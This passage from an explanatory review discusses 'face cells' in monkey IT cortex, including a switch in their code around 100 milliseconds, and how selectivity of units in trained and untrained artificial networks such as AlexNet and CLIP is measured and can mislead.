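The cells responded more slowly to hidden faces than to visible ones. In the two monkeys, the response to a visible face exceeded the response to the rest of the scene after 92 and 97 milliseconds, and the response to a hidden face did so after 119 and 139. Reviewers of *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* thought the delay cast doubt on the team's interpretation. They also asked about another oddity, the cells' response to the feet of upside-down bodies. Because each electrode picked up several cells, they suggested that a few body cells might be mixed in with the face cells.

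If the interpretation is right, the cells respond to a place where a face is likely, even when no facial feature is visible. In Sharma's experiment, they responded to parts even when people saw no face. Both results count against the idea that the cells respond only to faces, but they support different alternatives. If a cell responds to the likely presence of a face, its response is still related to faces, even though no face has to be visible.

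### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

All these experiments averaged each cell's response over a tenth of a second or more. Shi and colleagues compared the axes for faces and objects directly, then repeated the comparison in 20-millisecond windows.

In the main experiment, the team showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, all in grey, for 150 milliseconds each. They recorded from the middle face patch and from AM, the patch further forward, using long probes with hundreds of contacts. Only about half of the responsive cells in each patch passed the team's low threshold for face-selectivity. The team thinks this share is lower than in older studies because these probes also pick up small, poorly separated and weakly responsive cells, and because part of the probe often lay outside the patch.

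Like Bao's team, they described each picture by the activity of a late layer of AlexNet, here reduced to 60 dimensions. For each cell, they then found the axis that best predicted its responses to objects and the axis that best predicted its responses to faces. They could do this reliably for 151 face-selective cells in the middle patch and 76 in AM, so the results cover only these cells.

When responses were averaged over their whole duration, nearly all the axes for objects pointed towards the region of faces, as the general view predicts. The axes for faces pointed in many different directions. A cell's axis for faces could not predict its responses to objects at all, and its axis for objects could not predict its responses to faces.

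The shorter windows explained the mismatch. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, a cell's axes for faces and objects were aligned, and both pointed towards faces. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axis reversed along the main dimensions of the space, while the object axis did not change. The reversal was clear in 62 per cent of cells in the middle patch and 57 per cent in AM. It took less than 20 milliseconds and happened at about the same time across the population, though slightly later in AM than in the middle patch.

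A cell's axis can reverse without the cell coming to prefer objects. For example, a simplified cell might be shown four pictures that lie along a dimension from objects to faces.

| Picture | Position on the dimension | Early response | Late response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Apple | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Face A | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Face B | 4 | 25 | 15 | 20 |

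In the early period, the response rises by 5 with each step, whatever the picture. In the late period, it still rises from the clock to the apple but falls from face A to face B. The average over both periods is the same for the two faces, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the cell does not distinguish them. The cell responds more to faces than to objects in both periods, and its selectivity index is 0.5 in the early period and 0.4 in the late one, so the index barely reflects the change.

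As the main dimensions reversed, cells became tuned to finer differences between faces. One cell began to respond to a combination of the distance between the eyes, the shape of the chin and the complexion. The team needed 79 dimensions to account for 90 per cent of the variation in the population's early responses to faces, and 91 dimensions to account for the same share in the late responses.

To see whether the change in the cells' code over time was useful, Shi and colleagues reconstructed the faces from the cells' activity. With only a few cells, the early responses gave the best reconstructions, but with many cells the late ones did. A decoder trained on early responses failed completely on late ones, and vice versa. Even when artificial faces varied only in fine details, the cells' late responses separated individuals better than their early ones. The researchers therefore propose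 that the early code detects faces and the late code tells them apart.

### What triggers the change

A strong response alone did not make a cell change its tuning, as it might if the change came from fatigue. The team compared the 100 objects that excited the cells most with the 100 faces that excited them least. The objects produced an average response 1.29 times as large, but only the faces changed the tuning. Pictures of animal bodies without faces did not change it either, even when they excited the cells more than some faces did. Noisy or partly covered faces could change it even when the responses were fairly weak.

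These comparisons help explain the earlier results. A body can excite a face cell, as Arcaro's experiment also showed, without changing how the cell codes images. Illusory faces changed the code less than real faces did, and the change for dog faces varied. So Sharma's pictures may have revealed mainly the general code, and the cells' insensitivity to facial layout may not extend to the later response to a real face. Nobody has yet tested this by repeating the shuffling experiment in short time windows.

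Many cells in other parts of IT cortex also changed their axis for the kind of picture they preferred, though usually less strongly and consistently than cells in face patches. The mechanism may therefore be general, even where it produces a code for faces.

Shi and colleagues think that connections between cells within a patch produce the change. The change came later in AM than in the middle patch, so signals returning from AM are unlikely to have caused it in the middle patch. But Tsao, the team's senior member, said in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) that they "don't have clinching evidence" against signals from higher areas being the cause.

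### How far this settles the dispute

Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist at the Université de Montréal who did not work on the study, told The Transmitter that the two theories had been describing the same thing at different times. The evidence fits this well. The axes for objects point towards faces, so a cell's responses to objects predict how much it prefers faces, as Vinken and colleagues found. Those responses do not predict which faces the cell prefers once the code has changed, and on this point the face-specific view is right.

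But the axis a cell uses for faces may be the only thing specific to them, since the features along it may not be. Even the late axes are directions in a space of features from a network trained on objects, and those features predicted the responses to faces quite well. A defender of the general view could accept all the measurements and argue that IT cortex applies one procedure to everything, first finding the kind of object and then its details. The weaker changes outside the face patches give that argument some support.

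The purpose of the change is also uncertain. Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, called the discovery a clear advance but suggested to The Transmitter that the change might reflect conscious experience, or how the brain organises the image, rather than a step from detection to discrimination. Yuelin Shi, who led the study, replied that these could describe one process at different levels. The team plans to train monkeys to report when they see a face. Tsao predicts that burnt toast will trigger the change in code if, and only if, it looks like a face to the viewer.

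For now, "face cell" means a cell that has passed a particular test, and the result depends on which pictures are shown and when the response is measured. A cell that prefers faces to any ordinary object may respond just as strongly to an evolved image that few people would call a face. Shi's team classified cells by their strongest preference for faces between 80 and 140 milliseconds, a period that includes the change of code. The same firing rate could indicate that an image looks much like a face at 90 milliseconds and that the eyes are far apart at 130. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, told The Transmitter that researchers should abandon the strict definition of tuning as a fixed response to particular stimuli.

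### The same test on AlexNet

Shi and colleagues also tested units in AlexNet. They took the 126 most face-selective units in the layer they had used to describe the pictures and calculated each unit's axis for faces and its axis for objects, as they had for the cells. The two axes were correlated. The face-selective units therefore differed from the face-selective cells in how their responses varied from one face to another, although both preferred faces to objects.

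This was a check on the method more than a discovery about networks. The team had built the feature space from the same layer's activity, so each unit had a single axis in it almost by definition. The space also described faces less completely than objects, which alone might have made the cells' two axes look different. The units' axes stayed correlated despite this, so the method probably did not cause the difference in the cells. The units were also only moderately selective, with indices from 0.23 to 0.46, so some would have failed the usual cut-off of one third.

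A more basic difference is that AlexNet passes signals in one direction only, so a unit cannot change its code while the picture is in view, as it could in a network whose units feed back on one another. The team trained a small network with such feedback, made of 100 units, to receive a pattern of inputs and reverse it one step later. It learned to do so through units inhibiting their neighbours, which shows that such connections are enough to reverse an axis. But the team trained the network to produce exactly this reversal, so it remains unknown whether a network would develop one just by learning to recognise faces.

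## Measuring the selectivity of units in trained networks

Researchers can record the output of every unit in a network for every picture, which electrodes cannot do for a brain. Gale and colleagues recorded the responses of 5,210 units in AlexNet to 721,536 photographs, whereas one of the most thorough recordings from a face patch, by Tsao's group, covered 405 cells and 96 pictures. A trained network also gives the same output each time it receives the same picture, so researchers do not need to average repeated responses to remove noise. Failing to find a detector in a network is therefore good evidence that the network has none, at least for the classes in the pictures.

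The choice of measure matters as much for artificial networks as for brains. Researchers using different measures on similar networks have reported either many object detectors or none.

### From a face unit to a Spider-Man unit

Le and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then searched it for a unit that detected faces. They tested each unit on 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit, they tried 20 activation thresholds, counted every picture that exceeded the threshold as a face, and kept the threshold that gave the most correct answers. The best unit classified 81.7 per cent of the pictures correctly.

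A unit that never responded would have scored 64.8 per cent, because most of the pictures did not show faces. The best unit in the same network before training scored 67 per cent, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74 per cent. When the team removed frames with faces from the training set, the best unit scored only 72.5 per cent. Training therefore produced a unit that detected faces better than any of the simple filters, but it was wrong about nearly one picture in five. The best units for cats' faces and human bodies scored about 75 and 77 per cent.

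Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network with AlexNet's design that was trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The network was given no object labels, yet 141 of the 256 units at its last convolutional stage seemed to respond to particular objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. The number of units that responded to an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

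Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judges with a program and a large set of labelled pictures, which made it practical to compare many networks. Goh and colleagues then found units in CLIP that respond to a person's photograph, drawing and written name. The captions in CLIP's training data often contain names, which would explain why it links faces with names. Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own, and only Donald Trump had one in every version they examined. Schwettmann (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers*, later reported that language models pretrained on text alone have units selective for images and text of similar meaning.

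### Judging a unit by its strongest responses

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to look at the pictures that produce its largest outputs. Zhou and colleagues showed the top 60 pictures for each unit to people online, and asked them to name a common theme and mark any pictures that did not fit it. A unit's precision is the share of its top pictures that fit the theme. Units with a precision above 75 per cent counted as detectors of their theme, and about 60 per cent of the units in each layer met this threshold.

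The 60 pictures that activate a unit most are a tiny sample from one end of its range. Gale and colleagues used a version of precision that needs no judges, which counts how many of the top 60 photographs came from the same category in ImageNet, the collection on which AlexNet was trained. For one AlexNet unit, 59 of the 60 were Monarch butterflies. But the collection they tested contained 1,241 Monarchs. The other 1,182 were scattered through the rest of the unit's range, and 72 of them produced no output.

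| Measure | Score of the butterfly unit |
|---|---|
| Monarchs among its 60 strongest responses | 98% |
| Selectivity index for Monarchs | 0.92 |
| Share of all Monarchs that reach the top 60 | 5% |

A unit's weaker responses can also differ in kind from its strongest ones, which looking only at the top pictures would miss. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 pictures spanning the range of outputs of a CLIP unit that responds to East Africa. The largest outputs came from flags and country names, but the medium ones, which are much more common, came mostly from pictures of people and seemed to depend on ethnicity.

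They did the same with about 650 pictures for the Trump unit. More than 90 per cent of the pictures that drove it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, while pictures of colleagues such as Mike Pence produced weaker responses. That percentage is still a precision, so it doesn't measure how many pictures of Trump fall below that level.

Goh and colleagues judged that 76 per cent of a sample of 50 CLIP units had a single interpretable meaning. A further 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things, as might happen if features share units, and they could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent. One unit responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The judgements rested mainly on each unit's strongest responses, so 76 per cent is probably an overestimate of the share of units that respond to only one thing.

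Activation maximisation creates a picture that strongly activates a unit, instead of searching for one. As Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* explains, the method starts from an arbitrary picture and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the unit's output. In a network trained on handwritten digits, this produced lines and curves for units in early layers and whole digits for units in late layers. In networks trained on photographs, adjusting single pixels usually produces something close to noise, so newer versions use an image generator, as XDream does for biological neurons.

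Gale and colleagues made 100 such pictures for each of 3,299 AlexNet units and asked volunteers whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least four in five volunteers said yes for 59 per cent of the output units, but for only 4 and 3 per cent of the hidden units in two layers. Even when volunteers agreed on an object in a hidden unit's pictures, it matched the category of the photograph that most excited the unit in only about a third of cases in one layer and a quarter in the other. The method can find one thing that drives a unit strongly, but it does not show how the unit responds to everything else.

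### What an average hides

In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues applied the selectivity index to network units. Their version, class-conditional mean selectivity, compares a unit's average response to the class that has the highest average with its average response to all the other pictures.

Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, found average indices of 0.84 and 0.85 in AlexNet's two fully connected hidden layers. These are not comparable with the similar averages of 0.90 and 0.87 that Tsao's group found in the middle face patch, because Tsao's group chose faces in advance, while the network index uses whichever of 1,000 classes gives the highest average for that unit. With so many classes, nearly any unit will respond more to one than to the others.

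The large number of zero outputs raises the index further. The butterfly unit gave no output for more than four in five of the photographs, so its average output for other classes was small, and any class that moderately excited it would have had a high index. Another unit had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its strongest responses was orangutans, at 14 per cent, so it would be wrong to call it a maypole unit.

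The index can also be much too low. Suppose a unit's output is 0.9 for every butterfly and 0.8 for everything else. A threshold of 0.85 would separate the two perfectly, yet the index is (0.9 − 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.06. By contrast, a unit that responds to one butterfly picture and nothing else has an index of 1.

### Overlap with labelled objects

Network Dissection uses the fact that a convolutional unit gives an output at every position in a picture. Bau and colleagues assembled pictures in which people had outlined examples of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts and materials. For each unit, they marked the areas of each picture where its output was in the top 0.5 per cent of its outputs across all the pictures. They then scored each pairing of unit and concept by dividing the area inside both the marks and the concept's outlines by the area inside either. Khosla and Wehbe later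 used the same score for their models of brain areas.

The threshold for a detector, also 0.04, is very lenient. If the marked and outlined areas are equal in size, a unit can reach it with only about 8 per cent of its marked area inside the outlines.

The score also depends on how much space a concept takes up. If beds fill 5 per cent of the total area, a unit that marks 0.5 per cent can score at most 0.5 / 5 = 0.1, even if everything it marks is inside a bed. Bau and colleagues point out that moving the threshold changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. This stable ranking justifies using the score to compare networks, but it doesn't justify calling the units that pass the threshold "detectors".

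The method can find only concepts that somebody has labelled, and its description of a unit sometimes differs from a person's. For one unit, people wrote "windows", but the method's label was "chequered". In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, independent raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels and 91 per cent of those written by people.

In its most important experiment, the team applied the kind of rotation described earlier for "face" and "red" units, replacing the 256 units of one AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures carried exactly the same information, but the number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80 per cent. The original units therefore matched nameable concepts far more often than random directions in the same space did.

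David Bau said in Hardesty's *New technique elucidates the inner workings of neural networks* (2017) that networks seem to be "trying to approximate getting a grandmother neuron". The rotation shows that single units are special in some way, but not that they are close to being grandmother cells. Some units in the study responded to two things, such as horses and dogs.

### Hits, false alarms and rare classes

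None of these measures directly tests whether a unit is a detector, which depends on its hits, its false alarms and how rare the class is. Suppose a unit fires for 90 per cent of faces and 5 per cent of other pictures, and 2 per cent of pictures show a face. Among 10,000 pictures, it fires for 180 of the 200 faces and 490 of the 9,800 others, so only 180 / 670, or 27 per cent, of its firings mark a face. In general, if h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of pictures that show the class,

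share of firings that are correct = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The same unit looks excellent or useless depending on the test set.

| Share of pictures that show the class | Share of the unit's firings that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 35%, as in the test by Le and colleagues | 91% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 0.1%, about one ImageNet category | 2% |

For each unit, Gale and colleagues searched for the class and threshold that gave the largest difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The largest difference for any unit was 0.91, for one that also preferred Monarchs. For every unit they tested, at least 96 per cent of the pictures above its best threshold came from other classes. When they raised the Monarch unit's threshold until almost every picture above it showed a butterfly, most of the butterfly pictures fell below it. They concluded that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no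 object detectors.

They are right that nobody could use one of these units alone to find butterflies. But much of the result is explained by the rarity of each class, which makes the units look less selective than they would in a typical brain experiment. A difference of 0.91 could come from a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent. In Gale's collection, such a unit would respond to about 1,180 butterflies and 29,000 other pictures. If it were shown 96 pictures including 16 butterflies, the proportion of faces that Tsao's group used, it would respond to about 15 butterflies and three other things, and would look like a butterfly cell. However, 0.91 was the highest score among 5,210 units and 1,000 classes, whereas nearly every responsive cell in the middle face patch prefers the same class, faces.

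One of the stricter measures is too strict. It is the share of a class's pictures that produce a larger output from a unit than every picture outside the class, so one odd picture can ruin the unit's score. The 2019 study found averages below 0.25 per cent in the hidden layers. But the output units, each of which stands for one category by design, averaged only about 5 per cent before the final step that turns their outputs into probabilities, even though the network had classified all these photographs correctly. The network classifies a picture of a goldfinch correctly when the goldfinch unit has a larger output than the other 999 output units for that picture. The goldfinch unit can still score low on this measure if its output is even larger for a few pictures from other categories.

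Gale and colleagues also checked units that had qualified as bus detectors under Network Dissection in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended account of the method. These units had the highest overlap scores for buses in three networks (for VGG-16, the better of two that tied). Gale and colleagues tested them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed a school bus, trolleybus or minibus.

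| Network | Trained to recognise | Overlap score | Buses among its 100 strongest responses | Buses with any response | Other pictures with any response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Objects | 0.11 | 0 | 99% | 82% |
| GoogLeNet | Scenes | 0.17 | 27 | 100% | 91% |
| VGG-16 | Scenes | 0.15 | 53 | 99% | 49% |

Buses made up 0.3 per cent of the photographs, so 27 and 53 buses in the top 100 are far more than chance would give, and all three units responded more to buses on average. However, none would have met the 75 per cent standard, and the first unit's strongest responses were all to other things. Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels, since ImageNet gives each photograph one category and a street scene labelled "traffic light" may well contain a bus.

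### Fully selective units in recurrent networks

Some units do respond more to every member of a class than to anything else. In 2014 and 2016, Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol and a co-author of Gale's studies, and his colleagues reported many such units in small recurrent networks, which can remember a sequence because they feed their own activity back as input. The networks had to recall lists of words, and one unit responded more to every word containing the letter j than to any word without it.

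Bowers's explanation is that holding several words in memory at once makes shared units ambiguous. Suppose four units represent four words by these patterns.

| Word | Pattern |
|---|---|
| cat | 1 1 0 0 |
| dog | 0 0 1 1 |
| sun | 1 0 1 0 |
| cup | 0 1 0 1 |

If the network holds "cat" and "dog" together, the sum of their patterns is 1 1 1 1. "Sun" and "cup" have the same sum, so it doesn't identify which pair the network is holding. A separate unit for each word removes the problem. Consistent with this, fully selective units did not appear when the same kind of network learned words one at a time, and AlexNet, which processes one picture at a time, has none in its hidden layers. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the selective units may instead have appeared because Bowers's networks were very small.

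### Why a useful unit need not be a detector

A unit's output goes to the next layer, which combines it with many others. Suppose three units like the one in the base-rate example each fire for 90 per cent of faces and 5 per cent of other pictures, and their mistakes are independent. A unit in the next layer that fires only when all three do will respond to 0.9³ = 73 per cent of faces and 0.05³ = 0.0125 per cent of other pictures. Even if only 2 per cent of pictures show a face, 99 per cent of its firings will be for faces. In practice, the gain is smaller because units share some mistakes, as neurons do.

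A few CLIP units can be useful for classifying images even when each is imperfect. Goh and colleagues built a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 categories that used an average of only three CLIP units per category. Its top five guesses included the right answer for 56.4 per cent of pictures, against 0.5 per cent for random guessing. CLIP also seems to recognise some things for which it has no convenient unit. OpenAI reported that CLIP can often recognise San Francisco in a photograph, but that nobody could find a San Francisco unit or a simple combination of units such as "California" and "city".

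Selectivity for a class may also be a poor guide to a unit's importance. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reported that silencing unselective units did more harm than silencing selective ones, although networks with both kinds performed best.

Networks trained to recognise faces provide an even clearer example of useful units that detect nothing in particular. Connor Parde and colleagues studied the 512 units in the last layer before the output of such a network, using 22,357 pictures of 3,531 people. Identity accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in an average unit's output, and for at least 66 per cent in every unit. Random outputs would give about 16 per cent, because there were only about six pictures per person. About 72 per cent of the units also distinguished men from women, and 55 per cent carried some information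 about the angle of the head, though both effects were much weaker than that of identity.

So most units carried mixed information about the face, and few if any were dedicated to a person, to gender or to viewpoint. Together, though, the units represented all three very well. Identification remained nearly perfect as the team discarded units at random, and first dropped substantially when only 16 were left. With all 512 units, a simple readout classified gender correctly for 91 per cent of pictures and estimated the angle of the head to within about seven degrees. Identity, gender and viewpoint lay along largely separate directions in the activity space, but those directions did not line up with single units.

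In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) reported an apparently opposite result. They gave a face-recognition network 500 photographs of 50 celebrities and found units in every layer that responded differently to different people. Some of these units responded distinctively to one celebrity and others to several. Units that failed the test for this selectivity could not distinguish people, while those that passed could also distinguish 50 new faces.

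The two results are compatible because a unit can respond distinctively to one person in a small group and still vary with everyone's identity. A unit that responds distinctively to one celebrity in 50 would, at the same rate, do so for about 70 of the 3,531 people in Parde's set. A label such as "single-identity unit" therefore describes the unit's response to those 50 people and would probably not hold in a larger test.

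### Recent comparisons of the measures

*Selective Is Selective, or Not* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) tested four common measures of face-selectivity on one network, a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects, using pictures designed for locating category areas in brain scans. The selectivity index, with a cut-off of 0.3, classed up to 20 per cent of the units in a layer as face-selective. The other three measures, a d′ above 0.65 and two kinds of statistical test, each classed at most 3 per cent.

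Summarising each channel by a single number, as many studies do, changed the ranking of the measures. The d′ measure then classed the most channels as selective, up to 35 per cent. One likely reason is that pooling over positions reduces the variation within each class, which raises d′. A statement such as "20 per cent of units prefer faces" therefore means little without the measure, the cut-off and a definition of a unit.

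The measures' rankings of channels also differed from a ranking by how much silencing each channel harmed the network. The selectivity index came closest, with a correlation of only 0.29 in magnitude. Yet when Lado and Dobs used the 96 channels chosen by each measure to identify 100 people, accuracy was about the same for all four measures. Parde's experiment suggests that almost any 96 units from a suitable layer might do well, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that the measures are equally good. The comparison covers one category and mainly one network, so the percentages may not hold for other categories or networks.

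Robinson (2025), in *What governs emergence brain like specialized neurons*, returned to the rotation experiment's question of whether single units are special compared with other directions in the same space. Robinson examined convolutional networks and vision Transformers trained in several ways, and found specialised units in some models but not all. Some of the Transformers had surprisingly high specialisation at layer outputs that pass through no nonlinear function, so a nonlinearity acting on each unit separately can't fully explain why meanings line up with units.

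### The missing hand units

Researchers have studied selectivity for hands much less than selectivity for faces. Le and colleagues cited both hand cells and face cells in monkeys, but tested their network only on human faces, cat faces and human bodies. Gale's tests on AlexNet could not have found a hand unit, because ImageNet has no category for hands. Zhou's method could have found one because people could write "hand" as a unit's theme, and Bau's could have because the labelled pictures included 234 kinds of object part, but neither study specifically mentions one.

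At least one network probably has a unit that responds more to hands than to most things, since networks have so many units and the usual thresholds can be lenient. But nobody seems to have tested a network unit with the controls that Desimone's group used on its two hand cells, such as filling the gaps between the fingers. These controls would be easy to run on every unit in a network.

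## Training experiments: what makes selective units appear

Measuring a trained network can show that a unit prefers faces, but not why. To find the cause, researchers change one thing, such as the task, the pictures or the architecture (how the units connect), then train the network again from the start and look for selective units. Biologists can rarely run similar experiments, because they can't raise the same monkey twice, and a monkey raised without seeing faces still has the genes and other senses of its species.

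A positive result shows that one kind of training is enough to produce selective units in one kind of network, but brains may acquire their selective cells in another way.

### One network for faces and objects

In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues asked whether the brain processes faces separately because that is an efficient way to recognise both faces and objects. They trained one network to identify people from photographs of their faces and another to name kinds of object. The features each network learned worked poorly for the other's task. They trained a third network on both tasks at once. Faces and objects passed through the same layers, and the training did not reward the network for keeping them apart. It did about as well on each task as the network trained only on that task.

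To find out whether the two tasks used the same filters, the team silenced filters and measured how much the errors on each task increased. This gave two rankings of the filters in a layer, one by importance for faces and one for objects. They then silenced the top filters in one ranking together and tested the network on both tasks.

Suppose a network gets 80 per cent of faces and 70 per cent of objects right. If the tasks share filters, silencing the ones that matter most for faces should lower both scores, perhaps to 40 per cent. If the tasks use separate filters, the face score should fall to 40 per cent while the object score stays near 70. Silencing the object filters must also lower the object score and leave the face score nearly unchanged. Otherwise, the first result might only mean that any damage to the network affects face recognition more.

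In the later layers of the combined network, silencing the face filters mainly harmed face recognition, and silencing the object filters mainly harmed object recognition. The early layers showed much less separation between the two tasks, which makes sense if both start from the same edges and colours.

As a control, the team replaced faces with other categories, including food and cars, and trained networks to make fine distinctions within them as well as to recognise objects in general. The networks also separated these tasks, to varying degrees. Other categories can therefore get their own filters, and a network doesn't need anything built in for faces. In this experiment, a "face filter" is one the network needs for recognising faces, and it may also respond to many other things.

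Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, used the combined network to study illusory faces. They compared it with four other networks trained on different mixtures of tasks, and with recordings of the magnetic fields produced by 22 people's brains. The people and the networks saw the same 96 pictures, 32 each of real faces, objects with illusory faces, and matching objects without them. For every pair of pictures, the researchers calculated how much the responses to the two pictures differed, then correlated the networks' differences with the brain's.

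| What the network learned | Highest correlation with the brain |
|---|---|
| To name objects | 0.14 |
| To name objects and identify people | 0.13 |
| To name objects and detect faces | 0.13 |
| To identify people | 0.08 |
| To identify people and detect objects | 0.07 |

Training networks to name objects improved the match, and training them to identify people as well did not improve it further. But only the network trained on both tasks relied on face-like features, such as "eyes", when it classified an illusory face as a face, as people do. The correlations cover all 96 pictures, so they mostly reflect how the networks represent real faces and ordinary objects. The reliance on "eyes" is better evidence about the illusion itself, though it comes from one network of each kind.

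### Training without labels

All these networks learned from labelled pictures. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet without labels, using a method called Barlow Twins. (The name honours Horace Barlow, who also argued that the senses recode their input to remove redundancy.) The method makes two altered versions of each picture, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. It then adjusts the network to reduce

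loss = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across many pictures, between output i for the first version and output j for the second. The first term is small when each output stays the same for both versions of a picture. The second term, weighted by λ, is small when different outputs carry different information. The formula does not refer to faces or any other category.

The team then looked for selective units by showing the network the pictures that experimenters use to find category areas in brain scans. They found separate groups of units for faces, bodies, scenes and written words, often within the same layer. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7 per cent of the units preferred one of these four categories. The units showed the same preferences with a second set of colour pictures, which included many more kinds of object.

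When the team silenced the face units, the ten most affected ImageNet categories lost an average of 53 percentage points of accuracy. ImageNet has no category for faces, so these were dog breeds and things usually photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Silencing the scene units slightly improved accuracy on the same ten categories. Silencing the word units impaired recognition of padlocks and dust jackets, but also of insects. Silencing random groups of the same size produced no such pattern. The units therefore contribute to recognition, but of a wider range of pictures than their labels suggest.

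Prince and colleagues also used the face units to predict how strongly the human fusiform face area responds to photographs. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for a network trained only to identify people. The difference may be partly because the photographs showed everyday scenes, most of which look nothing like the portraits the second network was trained on. Janini and Cichy (August 2026) reported in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* that face and scene units from label-free networks share most of the known preferences of the corresponding human areas, such as those for curved shapes and living things.

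A conference paper by van Dyck and Dobs (2025), *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity*, examined the boundaries between groups of selective units. In an AlexNet trained to recognise objects, up to about 12 per cent of the units in a layer preferred faces to all five other kinds of picture, and up to about 2 per cent preferred bodies. Another 2 per cent or so preferred both faces and bodies to everything else. These mixed units were about as useful as face units for identifying people and as body units for telling an arm from a leg. On new pictures, the three groups formed a continuum without clear gaps, so the borders between them were a product of the statistical test.

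### Networks and monkeys that never saw a face

A network trained without labels can still be exposed to thousands of faces, because many ImageNet photographs include people. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore removed pictures containing faces. Software screened the pictures, then two people checked them, and any picture in which either person saw the face of a human, another primate or a cartoon character was discarded. This left 662,619 training pictures in 736 categories.

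An AlexNet trained on these pictures still had channels that responded more to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object, though less selectively than the face channels of an ordinary AlexNet. With new final layers trained on faces, the deprived network told faces from objects about as well as the ordinary one, and was slightly better at telling people apart. So features learned from other things can produce a preference for faces, and training on faces makes it stronger. However, the pictures still included dogs and cats, whose faces also have two eyes above a nose and mouth.

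*Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) partly dealt with this problem. The team trained only the last layer of object-recognition networks to tell faces from objects. The networks then recognised upright faces better than inverted ones, and mistook 13 to 20 per cent of illusory faces for real faces, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of ordinary objects. The team assumed that the networks had seen no human faces during their original training on ImageNet, which is doubtful given how many pictures Xu's team had to remove. Their second experiment is more convincing, because the effects persisted in networks whose original training had also excluded animals.

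Monkeys raised without seeing faces give a partly different result. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, reported that such monkeys did not develop face patches. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review by members of the team, explains that for a year the carers wore masks that hid their faces but left their hands and bodies visible, and dividers kept the monkeys from seeing one another. Scans then showed regions for hands, bodies and scenes in their usual places, but none for faces. When the monkeys later saw faces, their face regions never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

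*Development of the macaque face-patch system* (Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues, 2017) reports that in monkeys raised normally, a preference for faces emerges in IT cortex between one month and two years of age. The deprived monkeys may therefore have missed the period in which face patches normally form.

The deprived monkeys and the deprived AlexNet are more alike than they first seem. Xu and colleagues point out that scans of the monkeys showed weak and variable responses to faces in the part of IT cortex where the patches should have been. A few weakly selective cells, scattered among others, could produce such a signal without forming a patch. The monkeys also differed from the network in more than what they saw. A monkey chooses where to look, and Arcaro and colleagues found that normally raised monkeys look at faces more than at other things from an early age, whereas a network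 receives each picture whole.

Other evidence suggests that some response to faces needs no visual experience. According to the review *Face processing in animal models*, Japanese macaques raised for months without seeing faces still preferred pictures of faces to other pictures. Their preference then narrowed to human or monkey faces, depending on which they were allowed to see. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports brain scans of people blind from birth, whose fusiform gyrus responded selectively when they felt 3D-printed faces. Blind people know faces by touch, so this selectivity may still depend on experience, though not on sight. The monkeys raised by masked carers could presumably touch their own faces too, yet they did not develop face patches. The two species may differ, or blind people may use the area for faces because of its connections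 to other parts of the brain. None of these networks has such connections.

### Selective units before any training

Face-selective units can appear in a network without any training. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grey pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They counted each position in a channel as a separate unit, which gave 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. On average, 250 of these responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures.

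This number is higher than chance would produce. At the team's threshold, about 43 of the 43,264 units would pass the statistical test by chance, and half of those would prefer faces. The face units also responded more to new sets of faces than to objects, and less to faces with scrambled parts. Their average selectivity was similar to that of face cells in monkey IT cortex.

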